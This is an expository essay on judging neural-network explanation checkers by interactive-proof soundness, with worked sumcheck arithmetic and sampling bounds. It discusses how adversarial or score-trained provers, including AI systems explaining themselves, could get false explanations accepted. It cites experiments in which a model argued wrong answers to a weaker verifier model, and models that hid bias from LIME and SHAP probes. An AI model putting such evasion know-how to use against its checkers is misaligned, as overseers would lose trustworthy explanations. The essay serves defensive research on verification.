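# Interactive-proof soundness as a standard for neural network explanation checkers

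## Interactive proofs and explanation checkers

An explanation checker is a procedure that takes a neural network and a proposed explanation of how it works, and accepts or rejects the explanation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, routinely use such procedures, usually by scoring an explanation and accepting it if the score is high enough. Theoretical computer scientists have studied a similar kind of checking since 1985, called interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power checks the claims of a more powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. The verifier is sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, can make it accept a false claim except with small probability.

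Interactive proofs are relevant to explanation checkers because someone who supplies an account of a network may have tried thousands and handed over one that passes the test. The checker receives the same document however the supplier produced it, but the value of a pass depends on the supplier. A pass is decent evidence if the supplier is a careful researcher who had one hypothesis and tested it once. It may mean very little if the supplier is an optimiser that trained on the test's score, a company that would like a particular answer on file, or an AI system describing its own workings.

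### The vocabulary of interpretability

A network computes its output through layers of simple units, and the numbers these units produce on a given input are called activations. A single activation rarely means much to a reader, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a group of activations encodes. For example, a feature might be that a name has already appeared in the sentence, or that a picture contains a right angle. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines this encoding precisely as a mapping from the activations of a group of neurons to the values of one variable in a simpler algorithm. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

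*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model common to much of this literature's experiments. The model has 144 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), twelve further layers of ordinary units, and roughly 32,000 connections. One of its best-studied behaviours is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John".

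A *circuit hypothesis* about that behaviour is a claim about which components and connections produce it. The usual test is activation patching. The checker runs the model on the original sentence but overwrites every connection outside the proposed circuit with its value from a corrupted sentence, in which a swapped name changes the right answer. If the prediction hardly changes, the circuit counts as faithful. Khadka's score is f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL measures the gap between the full model's next-word probabilities and the patched circuit's. KL_cut is the same gap with every connection cut, so f is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit.

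A *description in words* is an English text about what an activation encodes. Natural language autoencoders produce these descriptions with two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, so it rewards descriptions from which the second model can recover the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that this objective does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

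The least familiar form is the *proof outline*, a plan for bounding what a network does. It specifies which parts of the computation to follow exactly and which to replace with worst-case estimates. A program then uses the outline to derive a guarantee, such as a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

### Choosing an account because it passes

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations a supplier could choose from in a very small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then enumerated every circuit inside it and found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly when cut out and run alone. These circuits allowed on average about 536 consistent readings each in terms of logic gates, or some 45,000 accounts in total. They also searched in the other direction,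 starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might implement them, and found another 159 accounts. Most of these accounts contradict each other, although each one scores perfectly on its own criterion.

A deceptive supplier could choose whichever passing explanation suited it, without having to forge one. Méloux and colleagues allow that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the purpose is only to predict or steer the network. Whether the lack of uniqueness matters also depends on what an explanation claims. All 85 circuits support the claim that a part of the network can compute XOR on its own. But the test also accepts contradictory accounts of how the network computes XOR, which cannot both be true.

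More realistically sized networks leave similar room to choose among explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary task under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and converted each resulting circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 41.1 percent attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed set of components in the early layers, the most common answer, and 28.5 percent attributed it to a sparse set in the late layers, the second most common. An analyst could get whichever of these answers they preferred while staying within accepted practice. This is an inference, since Mahale studied honest variation and not cheating, and the study covers only one model and one task. The circuits do carry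 some signal, because at a fixed circuit size about 27 percent of pairs of statements disagreed, compared with 42 percent for random circuits.

Khadka goes further and builds a prover that learns from the test. The system removes connections from GPT-2 small one batch at a time, and its reward rises as the circuit shrinks but drops steeply once faithfulness falls below a target. Such a system might find circuits that merely score well, so Khadka checked whether the circuits contained the components that human analysts had found earlier, whether cutting them out of the full model destroyed the behaviour, and whether random circuits of the same size did as well. The circuits passed these controls, which is reassuring about this system on these behaviours. It is less reassuring about later systems, because their designers could include the controls in the reward.

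### What an interactive proof guarantees

Interactive proofs assume that the prover may try to get a false claim accepted. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of work they first presented in 1985, replace the written proof with an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim, but it may toss coins and base its questions on the results.

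*The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) works through a standard example about two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If it is false, the relabelled graph carries no information about the coin toss, so the prover is right half the time whatever it does. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar example about numbers, with n challenges at once, where a cheating prover passes them all with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

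In both examples the verifier hides its coins. Babai (1985), *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, independently introduced a closely related definition, with a verifier called Arthur and a prover called Merlin. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin tosses, and Arthur's messages are only random strings. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that hiding the coins does not enlarge the set of provable claims. This is useful for explanation checkers, because a random challenge can still work when the prover sees the verifier draw it, provided the prover has already made its claim.

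Two conditions define the thing. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, writes them with the conventional constants:

- Completeness: for every true claim x, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3 after talking to the honest prover.
- Soundness: for every false claim x, and for every prover P*, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3 after talking to P*.

The soundness error is the highest probability with which any allowed prover can get any false claim accepted, so these constants permit a soundness error of up to 1/3.

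The order of the quantifiers in the definition of soundness matters a great deal. The verifier is fixed first, and then an adversary who knows the verifier's program picks a false claim and a strategy. The adversary knows everything except the outcomes of coins the verifier has yet to toss, and the probability in the definition is taken only over coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier need not know what program it is interacting with and has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. If the order were swapped, so that for every dishonest strategy there exists some verifier that catches it, the condition would be much weaker. It would then describe a field that devises a new test after each new trick appears.

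A benchmark result is weaker in a different way, since it averages over a collection of cases. In *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) notes that we may know an AI model is right on 99 percent of typical inputs and still have no grounds to trust a particular answer. The same holds for explanations. Suppose a checker rejects 99 out of 100 false explanations in a test set but accepts the hundredth, and a prover can produce explanations of that kind at will. The checker's soundness error is then 1, or close to it.

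A rejection shows only that this prover failed to convince the verifier, which can happen even when the claim is true if the prover is incompetent. As lecture notes from Georgetown University stress, the definition of an interactive proof does not require false claims to have convincing refutations.

### Which provers, and how small an error

Soundness against "every prover" is called statistical if it covers provers with unlimited computing power, and computational if it covers only efficient provers, which run in polynomial time. Computer scientists call a protocol with only computational soundness an argument instead of a proof.

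Another protocol in Vadhan's survey shows where the difference comes from. The prover claims that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It shuffles the three colours at random, locks the colour of each point in its own box, and hands over the boxes. The verifier then picks one line at random and asks for the keys to the two boxes at its ends. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have matching ends, and the verifier has some chance of picking it. With real boxes, the protocol is sound against any prover. On a computer, a cryptographic commitment takes the place of the box, and some commitments bind only a prover who cannot solve certain hard problems. With such a commitment, soundness is only computational, because a prover with unlimited computing power could wait for the verifier's choice and then open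 the box to whichever colour it needs.

Computational soundness, the weaker kind, may well be enough for AI systems, because their computing power is large but bounded. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat an AI model as the prover and design protocols of both kinds. For the same class of computations, their statistically sound protocol needs a number of rounds that grows with the depth of the computation, while their computationally sound protocol needs only a constant number. The latter relies on the assumption that the model cannot break the underlying cryptography.

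The size of the error is easier to control, because the verifier can repeat the protocol. Suppose one run accepts a false claim with probability at most d, whatever strategy the prover uses. If the verifier runs the protocol k times with fresh coins and accepts only if every run accepts, it accepts a false claim with probability at most d to the power k. This holds even if the prover adapts between runs, since the bound d applies to each run for any strategy. With ten runs of the graph game, a cheating prover succeeds with probability less than one in a thousand.

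Each run must use fresh random coins. A deterministic test always gives the same verdict on the same network and account, so repeating it won't catch a false account that has passed once. Requiring every run to pass can also lead the verifier to reject honest provers. If a true claim passes a single run with probability 2/3, it passes ten in a row less than 2 percent of the time. The verifier should instead take a majority vote over the runs, which makes the chances of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one both fall exponentially, though no longer by the simple formula.

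### The sumcheck protocol, by hand

Sumcheck is a protocol for verifying the sum of a polynomial over a large number of points. It is the main building block in the proof that IP = PSPACE, which establishes which problems have interactive proofs. A very small example includes every part of the protocol.

Suppose a prover must report the sum of g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. Arithmetic is modulo 101, so each result is replaced by its remainder on division by 101. The values are g(0,0) = 2, g(0,1) = 2, g(1,0) = 3 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true sum is 13. A dishonest prover claims 14. The verifier could add these four values itself, but with 100 variables it would have to add 2^100 values, while the protocol would take only 100 rounds.

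In the first round, the verifier asks for the sum with x left as a variable. An honest prover adds g(X,0) = X + 2 and g(X,1) = 4X + 2 and sends 5X + 4. The verifier checks that the message has degree at most one, since x appears in g only to the first power, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. For 5X + 4, these values are 4 and 9, which add up to 13. A dishonest prover claiming 14 therefore cannot send this line. It sends, for example, 6X + 4, which passes the check because its values are 4 and 10. But two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0.

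The verifier now draws a random number from 0 to 100. Suppose it draws 10. The true line has the value 54 there and the liar's line has 64, so the liar must next defend another false claim, that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 64.

The second round does the same for y. The true line is g(10,Y) = 30Y + 12, whose values at 0 and 1 are 12 and 42, which sum to 54. The liar needs a sum of 64 and sends 40Y + 12, with values 12 and 52. The check passes again, and the two lines again meet at only one point. The verifier draws 7. The liar's line gives 292 there, which is 90 modulo 101. The verifier then computes g(10,7) itself, its only evaluation of g in the protocol, and gets 210 + 10 + 2 = 222, which is 20 modulo 101. It rejects because 90 is not 20.

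If the first draw had been 0, both lines would have given 4, and the remaining claim, g(0,0) + g(0,1) = 4, would have been true. The lying prover could then have behaved honestly, and the verifier would have accepted 14. The probability of that draw is 1/101. If the claim is still false in the second round, the prover has one more chance of at most 1/101, so the total error probability is at most 2/101, just under 2 percent. (The best possible liar achieves 201/10,201, which is slightly less.) MIT gives the general bound as m·d/|F|, for m variables, degree at most d in each variable, and |F| numbers in the system. Three independent runs reduce 2/101 to about one in 129,000. Replacing 101 with a sufficiently large prime can reduce the error as much in one run.

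This works partly because the prover commits to its line before it learns where the verifier will check it. If it had known the verifier would pick 10, it could have sent 90X + 63. Modulo 101, that line's values at 0 and 1 are 63 and 52, which add up to 14 as required, and its value at X = 10 is 54, which matches the true value. A lying prover can make its line match the true one at nearly any single point it chooses, so a verifier whose choice is predictable can't be relied on to catch the lie.

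The claim is also exact, since "the sum is 14" is either true or false. The rounds reduce it to a claim about the value of g at a single point, which the verifier can check by arithmetic. The claim that a circuit "largely explains" a behaviour has no obvious equivalent of this last step until someone defines "largely" and specifies the inputs.

Sumcheck also needs its degree check, which requires the prover to send a straight line. Without it, a lying prover could send a curve that agrees with 5X + 4 everywhere except at X = 1, where it takes the value 10 instead of 9. The values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 14, and the lie would survive 100 of the 101 possible draws. A straight line that gives the wrong total must differ from 5X + 4 almost everywhere, so almost any random draw exposes it. The colouring protocol has no such restriction and needs many more runs. In a graph with 1,000 edges,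 only one of them bad, a single run misses the bad edge 99.9 percent of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,900 runs to match what sumcheck achieved above in one.

Explanations in ordinary language seem closer to the colouring than to the polynomial. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that compared true descriptions of activations with false ones by measuring the error of the activation rebuilt from each. The true description had the lower error in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent alternatives that falsified one, two or four of its claims and left the rest unchanged. Chance would give 50 percent.

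## What a sound explanation checker would have to guarantee

A checker can be sound only about claims that are definitely true or false, like the one in the sumcheck example. "This neuron detects cities" becomes such a claim only when someone specifies what would count against it. The neuron will probably stay inactive on some texts that mention a city, so the checker needs a rule for which texts to count and how many of these exceptions are too many.

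### The parts of a claim

A checkable claim about a network names the network, a distribution of inputs, a property and a margin. Take the description "this neuron is active exactly when the text mentions a city". The network is GPT-2 small with one particular set of weights, and the inputs are random paragraphs from Wikipedia. The property is that the description correctly predicts whether the neuron is active on at least 99 percent of those paragraphs. The margin is how far short of 99 percent the description can fall before the checker has to catch it, say four percentage points. (Someone also has to decide whether a paragraph mentions a city. For now, suppose the checker can ask an oracle, a source of answers it cannot inspect, and that the oracle is always right.)

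With these numbers, the two conditions from interactive proofs become:

- Completeness: if the description is wrong on at most 1 percent of inputs, the checker accepts it from an honest prover with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if the description is wrong on more than 5 percent of inputs, the checker accepts it with probability at most d, whatever the description is and whoever supplied it.

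Let err(E) be the probability that explanation E is wrong about a random input, t the tolerated error rate, and m the margin. The checker has soundness error at most d if, for every explanation E with err(E) > t + m and every allowed prover, it accepts with probability at most d. If err(E) is between t and t + m, the checker may accept or reject. Any checker that works by sampling needs this gap, because no practical number of samples can distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 5.0001 percent.

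The city description is both the explanation and the claim, whereas a supplier offers a proof outline to support a separate claim, such as that the network is at least 90 percent accurate. Soundness then covers only the accuracy figure, so a checker could accept a confused outline for a true figure and still be sound. Soundness would guarantee that the outline is correct only if the claim included the outline's correctness.

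*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a definition with all of these parts. A local explanation of a classifier's decision on an input x consists of a region around x and a simple rule meant to match the classifier inside that region. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the rule and the classifier disagree. A user sets a threshold for acceptable local loss, and an auditor estimates how often the loss exceeds it. The auditor succeeds if, with high probability, its estimate is accurate up to a stated slack in both the threshold and the frequency. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard success as necessary but not sufficient for trust, since an explanation can match the classifier closely and still mislead in some other targeted way.

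A condition can look like soundness but have a weaker quantifier. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) treat a heat map of important pixels as a proof that a network gives an image a certain label. The usual test keeps the important pixels, greys out the rest and checks whether the network still gives the label. They point out that this tests only completeness. In one case, a network correctly labelled a picture of a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, but Gupta and colleagues found a mask that raised that probability to about 0.71, averaged over different numbers of visible pixels.

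Their own soundness condition limits how far a method's heat maps can raise the probability of any label above what the network gives on the full image. The condition applies to the worst label for each image but keeps the method fixed, so it gives no protection against a prover who abandons the method and searches for a mask directly. The frog mask shows that such a search can succeed.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero. *FAME* (2026) describes a less extreme version of this problem in programs that verify whether a set of input features is enough to fix a network's prediction. Some of these programs replace exact values with ranges that are certain to contain them. Whatever they certify is true, so their soundness error is also zero, but the ranges may be too wide to prove that a valid explanation is valid, in which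 case the program returns "don't know".

The word "sound" has another use in this literature. *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation sound if it gives enough information to explain a system's predictions causally. Soundness in the interactive-proof sense is a property of the checker rather than of an explanation, and it concerns the explanations that the checker should reject.

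### Behaviour, mechanism and understanding

An explanation can contain claims about how a network behaves, what mechanism produces that behaviour, or whether the explanation will enable a reader to understand the network. A claim about behaviour is true or false once someone fixes the distribution and the margin. There is often no agreement on what would make a claim about mechanism or understanding true.

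*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanisms. The paper requires a valid explanation to refer to real parts of the network, give a step-by-step causal chain and be falsifiable, meaning that its predictions could fail. Falsifiability is a sensible requirement for a science, but soundness needs more, because a falsifiable account may be false and still survive every test anyone has run. For a checker to be sound, each account must be either true or false, and a test must expose false accounts with a known probability.

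Researchers can define what would make an explanation true. They might define "this circuit produces the behaviour" as "overwriting everything outside the circuit changes the output by less than m on average". A checker can test whether that statement is true. But the statement describes how an altered network behaves, and two incompatible accounts of the mechanism can both satisfy it, as happened with the 85 XOR circuits.

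Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between surviving accounts by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that tend to accompany truth. One is being hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of log-accuracy minus complexity, so that every small edit lowers the score. This may well be a good sign when the explainer was not trying to maximize the score. But a prover that keeps editing its account until no small edit improves the score will reach such a maximum whether or not the account is true. Another virtue, fruitfulness, is harder to fake because it measures success on data the explainer did not have.

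Understanding depends on the reader as well as the network. A researcher could define it as the ability to predict the network's outputs on new inputs after reading the explanation, which gives a testable claim about a particular group of readers. Some would object that a person can predict well from a rule of thumb without understanding the network. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, restrict their theory of human verifiers to statements with a definite truth value, and they warn that checking a formal claim does not show that it captures the original sentence. Similarly, checking that readers can predict a network's outputs does not show that they understand the network.

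### Testing random inputs

For claims about behaviour, a very simple checker is sound. The prover submits a description, and the checker draws n fresh inputs from the distribution and accepts only if the description is right about all of them. A description that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 5 percent, 90 samples bring this down to 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 percent. The prover's computing power doesn't matter, because the prover only chooses the description, and does so before the checker draws the inputs.

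A checker needs about ln(1/d)/ε samples to catch a description that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with a probability d of missing it. Catching a description that is wrong on one input in a million, with a 1 percent chance of missing it, takes about 4.6 million samples. Errors this rare can matter, because a service that handles ten million requests a day would encounter about ten of them daily. A network with a hidden trigger phrase might also misbehave only on the rare inputs that contain it.

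Requiring a perfect score also rejects good descriptions. A description that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, which the claim about cities allows, passes all 90 samples only 40 percent of the time. If the checker instead draws 300 inputs and allows up to six errors, it accepts that description about 97 percent of the time, and accepts one that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs about 0.7 percent of the time. Distinguishing error rates closer together than 1 and 5 percent would require more samples.

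Sampling works less well when the prover can choose which inputs its explanation covers. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's setting, the auditor sees only a random sample of inputs, with the classifier's decision and the local explanation for each. To test the explanation at x, the auditor needs other sampled inputs from the region around x that the explanation covers. They prove that the number of samples required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the region's share of the distribution. In the extreme, the prover could shrink the region to x alone, and the explanation would get a perfect score while being uninformative.

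Even a well-meaning provider may have to use tiny regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the classifier labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. Any linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵏ of the data, where k is the number of dimensions. At 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion, and images have thousands of dimensions. They conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. For instance, an auditor that could run the classifier on realistic inputs of its own choosing could take its 90 samples inside the region.

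### What the prover is allowed to do

The guarantee for 90 samples holds only if the prover commits to its description before the checker draws the inputs. A prover who has already seen the inputs can write a description that is right about those 90 and wrong about nearly all others. Provers can do this on any published benchmark with a fixed test set.

Retries weaken the guarantee in a similar way. If a prover has 1,000 false descriptions and each has a 1 percent chance of passing, about ten will pass on average. If the checker draws fresh inputs for every submission, a second test will reject nearly all of these ten. But if the test set is fixed, they will pass every time, so a prover who can run the test in private can submit only those and almost always get a false description accepted.

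The checker can allow for retries by lowering the chance that each false description passes. The chance that at least one of N false descriptions passes is at most N times the chance for each, so keeping the total at 1 percent over 1,000 attempts requires an error of 1 in 100,000 per attempt. For descriptions that are wrong on 5 percent of inputs, this takes 225 samples instead of 90. Because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of N, the checker can even cover every possible description of a given length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of 50 words, and with a random test set of about 9,100 inputs, there is at most a 1 percent chance that any false one among them passes. Even a prover that reads the whole test set and tries every description probably won't find a false one that passes.

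This calculation assumes that the network, and the way the checker interprets descriptions, were fixed before anyone drew the test set. A prover who also trains the network can change it afterwards to match a false description on those 9,100 inputs. Even without seeing the test set, such a prover can train the network to behave differently on test inputs that look unusual. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on models that were biased on real data but produced unbiased-looking explanations. These models behaved differently on the artificially altered inputs that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, use to probe a model.

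If the prover helped train the checker, the two may have developed a shared code, so that the checker accepts a description for reasons an outside reader would not recognise. Natural language autoencoders raise this concern because their two models learn together.

### From honest provers to any prover

Besides these kinds of access, a guarantee has to specify how capable and how hostile a prover it covers. From weakest to strongest, it might cover:

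- an honest prover, who submits the best account it has;
- a sample of past explainers, whose accounts make up a test collection;
- a trained adversary, which is a particular model that someone has optimised to get false explanations accepted;
- any efficient prover, which is computational soundness;
- any prover at all, which is statistical soundness.

Experiments with trained adversaries can only give a lower bound on a checker's soundness error. If an adversary gets a false explanation accepted 20 percent of the time, the soundness error is at least 20 percent. If it fails, a better adversary may still succeed, and nobody can try them all. A guarantee against every efficient prover needs a proof, usually with a cryptographic assumption.

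Two experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that results with particular provers can be far from the worst case. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and decided whether to accept. When they told the prover to argue for a wrong answer, the verifier accepted 6.1 percent of the time. When they also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted 9.1 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In separate runs with the same pair, the prover tried to answer correctly, and the verifier accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers (14.9 percent) unchanged.

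The verifier accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate deception, probably because honest mistakes happen mostly on hard questions, where the verifier is weak too, whereas the deceptive prover argued for a wrong answer on all 198 questions. On a harder set of questions, the same verifier accepted 32 percent of the prover's wrong initial answers and only 25 percent of its right ones. The maximum probability of accepting a wrong answer, over all questions and prover strategies, could be far higher than any of these figures.

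The verdicts in the honest runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which states that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to language models in these roles. Its protocol hides the verifier's reasoning from the prover, which makes it harder for the prover to tailor its arguments to the verifier. The protocol can also allow retries, up to six in one configuration, and it gives the prover a summary of its earlier failures, which helps an honest prover correct itself. A deceptive prover with a 9.1 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in six independent attempts about 44 percent of the time. The real figure might be lower, because some questions are harder to lie about than others, or higher, because the summaries would help the prover improve its lie.

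### Checkers that make mistakes

A person who checks an explanation of a neural network will sometimes misread it, and the classical theory of interactive proofs doesn't account for such errors. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to verifiers who err. A review consists of several rounds, each with a question, an answer and a check. Let r be the probability that the verifier carries out a check correctly, and let q be the probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the verifier performs incorrectly, so it passes a round with probability at most 1 − r(1 − q). A true claim passes if the prover answers adequately and the verifier checks correctly, so it passes with probability at least the product of the probabilities of those two events.

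The verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the prover passes a round, the verifier divides the score by an upper bound on the chance that a false claim would have passed that round. A failed check sets the score to zero and ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 1 percent, the verifier accepts only when the score reaches 100. If the claim is false, the score cannot grow on average, because the chance of dropping to zero offsets any gain from a pass. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average reaches 100 with probability at most 1 in 100. This limit holds however the prover adapts its answers, even if the rounds are not independent.

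Suppose each check passes a false claim with probability 0.5 and a true claim with probability 0.97. The score doubles with each pass and first exceeds 100 on the seventh pass.

| Checks, all of which must pass | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 91% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 86% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |

Under this rule, no number of checks lets the checker accept at most 1 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones. If at least 16 of 20 checks must pass instead, it accepts about 0.6 percent of false claims and more than 99.9 percent of true ones. But this assumes that the twentieth check is as reliable as the first. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer with limited effort, who gives each check less attention as the number of checks grows. For such a reviewer, the 0.97 probability would fall.

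Checking in small pieces can still be worthwhile. In one example, a reviewer verifies the product of two matrices either by multiplying them out or by running five quick randomised tests. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time. The target error rates are at most 5 percent for accepting a false product and 10 percent for rejecting a true one. With the same total effort, full multiplication has error bounds of 6.2 percent for both, while the five tests have bounds of 3.3 and 8.9 percent, so only the five tests meet both targets. The reliability figures are assumptions, since no human took part.

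Accounts of networks may be more like another of the paper's examples, a conference schedule that must satisfy 100 requirements. If the schedule fails only one requirement, a random check finds the failure 1 percent of the time. A reviewer who performs each check correctly with probability 0.9 needs more than 300 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent. Over that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is almost zero. Similarly, if an account of GPT-2 small is wrong about one of its roughly 32,000 connections, most random checks would miss the error. Even a checker that never made mistakes would need about 147,000 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 1 percent.

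The prover can also try to influence which questions come up. In the schedule example, the reviewer writes the list of requirements before the conversation starts, so the prover's answers cannot change it. The reviewer can still follow up on suspicious answers, as long as each round has a fixed probability of including a random check from the list. Only the random checks count towards the guarantee, so if one round in five includes one, each passed round counts about a fifth as much.

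For an explanation checker, the bound on the reviewer's mistakes has to hold even against a prover whose answers are accurate but arranged to be hard to check. An average success rate across participants does not establish such a bound. The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. A prover who revises and resubmits a rejected explanation gets another chance to have it accepted, so the overall chance of acceptance grows with each attempt.

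### True statements that mislead

A prover may be able to mislead people using only true claims. Hinns and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which state how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. In their example, a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application. The bank tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the bank does not mention that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. A checker that tests whether the stated change reverses the decision will correctly accept the bank's explanation.

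Soundness can cover this case only if the claim says how the explanation was selected. Hinns and colleagues start with the set of admissible explanations, meaning those that the stated models and methods could produce. They then rank these by a rule, such as how few features each one changes. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. The claim "no admissible explanation changes fewer features" is then false for the bank's answer, and anyone who finds the counterfactual about gender can refute it. Confirming such a claim when it is true can be much harder, because the checker may have to search the whole set.

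The provider can also choose the ranking rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues give an example with five counterfactuals, where the one with the fewest changes alters gender. If the provider instead ranks them by distance on a normalised scale, the top one changes income, employment status and age, but not gender. Both rules are standard, and the final explanation doesn't show which one the provider originally planned to use.

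They also tested this kind of deception on a standard census dataset. The provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor found no departures from the stated rule in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. At that rate, an audit of ten random cases would miss the deception 43 percent of the time, and an audit of 56 would miss it 1 percent of the time. Checking more cases would still reveal only departures from the rule the provider chose to state.

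Quality scores are not much help either. In 25 of 100 paired runs, a search barred from changing sensitive features found explanations with fewer changes on average than an unrestricted search. The program stops at the first change that works, so restricting it sometimes leads to a better answer. With the full code and random seeds, an auditor can confirm that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but cannot tell how many other runs the provider threw away. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the seeds, which serves the same purpose as the commitment in sumcheck.

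### Whether the standard is too strict

Worst-case soundness may seem an odd requirement for a tool that people use to check their own explanations, since most of them are trying to get it right. A checker built to withstand every prover may also reject true explanations or need far more tests. *XAudit* (2022), which studies auditors who use explanations to test a model, offers some support for a less strict standard. It reports that the worst-case number of queries is pessimistic and that the average in experiments was much lower. However, it leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so its averages are for cases where the explainer can be trusted.

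Honest researchers can also run into the retry problem without noticing. Suppose a team generates 1,000 candidate descriptions of a neuron's behaviour, of which ten are true, and runs them through a checker that accepts 1 percent of false descriptions and 97 percent of true ones. About ten true and ten false descriptions pass, so about half of what the team publishes is wrong even though the checker met its stated error rates. Mahale's thousands of defensible settings for circuit discovery create the same risk, since a researcher may stop at the first result that looks sensible.

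The objection is partly right, because honest selection is much less dangerous than a deliberate search. Suppose one false description in a million exploits a blind spot in the checker and always passes. A team with 1,000 honest candidates has about a 0.1 percent chance of including one. An optimiser that trains on the checker's score could find the blind spot quickly and use it every time. An honest team may therefore need only a low average rate of false acceptance and a correction for the number of candidates it tried.

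That correction requires counting every variant tried, including those quickly dropped. For a system trained on the checker's score, there is no useful count to correct for, because at each training step the score shapes which descriptions the system produces next. An average over ordinary false descriptions is then a poor guide to the ones that training produces, even if the people running it don't intend to mislead anyone.

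## Checkers that compute a proven bound

Training a system on a checker's score is safe only if no false claim can earn a high score. A checker can meet this condition by proving a theorem about the network and using the explanation only to choose a proof strategy. A bad explanation then makes the theorem weaker but can't make it false. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built checkers of this kind for very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

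### How an explanation becomes a bound

The claim is a lower bound on a network's average score over a stated distribution of inputs, such as "this network is right on at least 95 percent of all sequences of four numbers". Its proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that reads the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that for every set of weights this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Q needs only one proof for each program. After that, anyone who runs C on a network and gets 0.95 has a proof that the network has an average score of at least 0.95.

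C could simply run the network on every input, which gives the exact score but takes far too long for most networks. It could also return zero without looking at the weights, which is quick and useless. The explanation makes something in between possible:

1. C sorts the inputs into groups that the explanation treats as alike.
2. For each group, it computes exactly the parts of the network that the explanation describes as doing the work.
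3. It replaces everything else with the values that would hurt the network most.
4. If the right answer still wins, C counts every input in the group as correct. Otherwise it counts them all as wrong.

Step 3 resembles activation patching, except that C overwrites a component with the worst values it could take. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Even if the explanation describes a component as unimportant, C calculates how much harm the component could do and accounts for it in the bound.

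### Why a false explanation can't raise the bound

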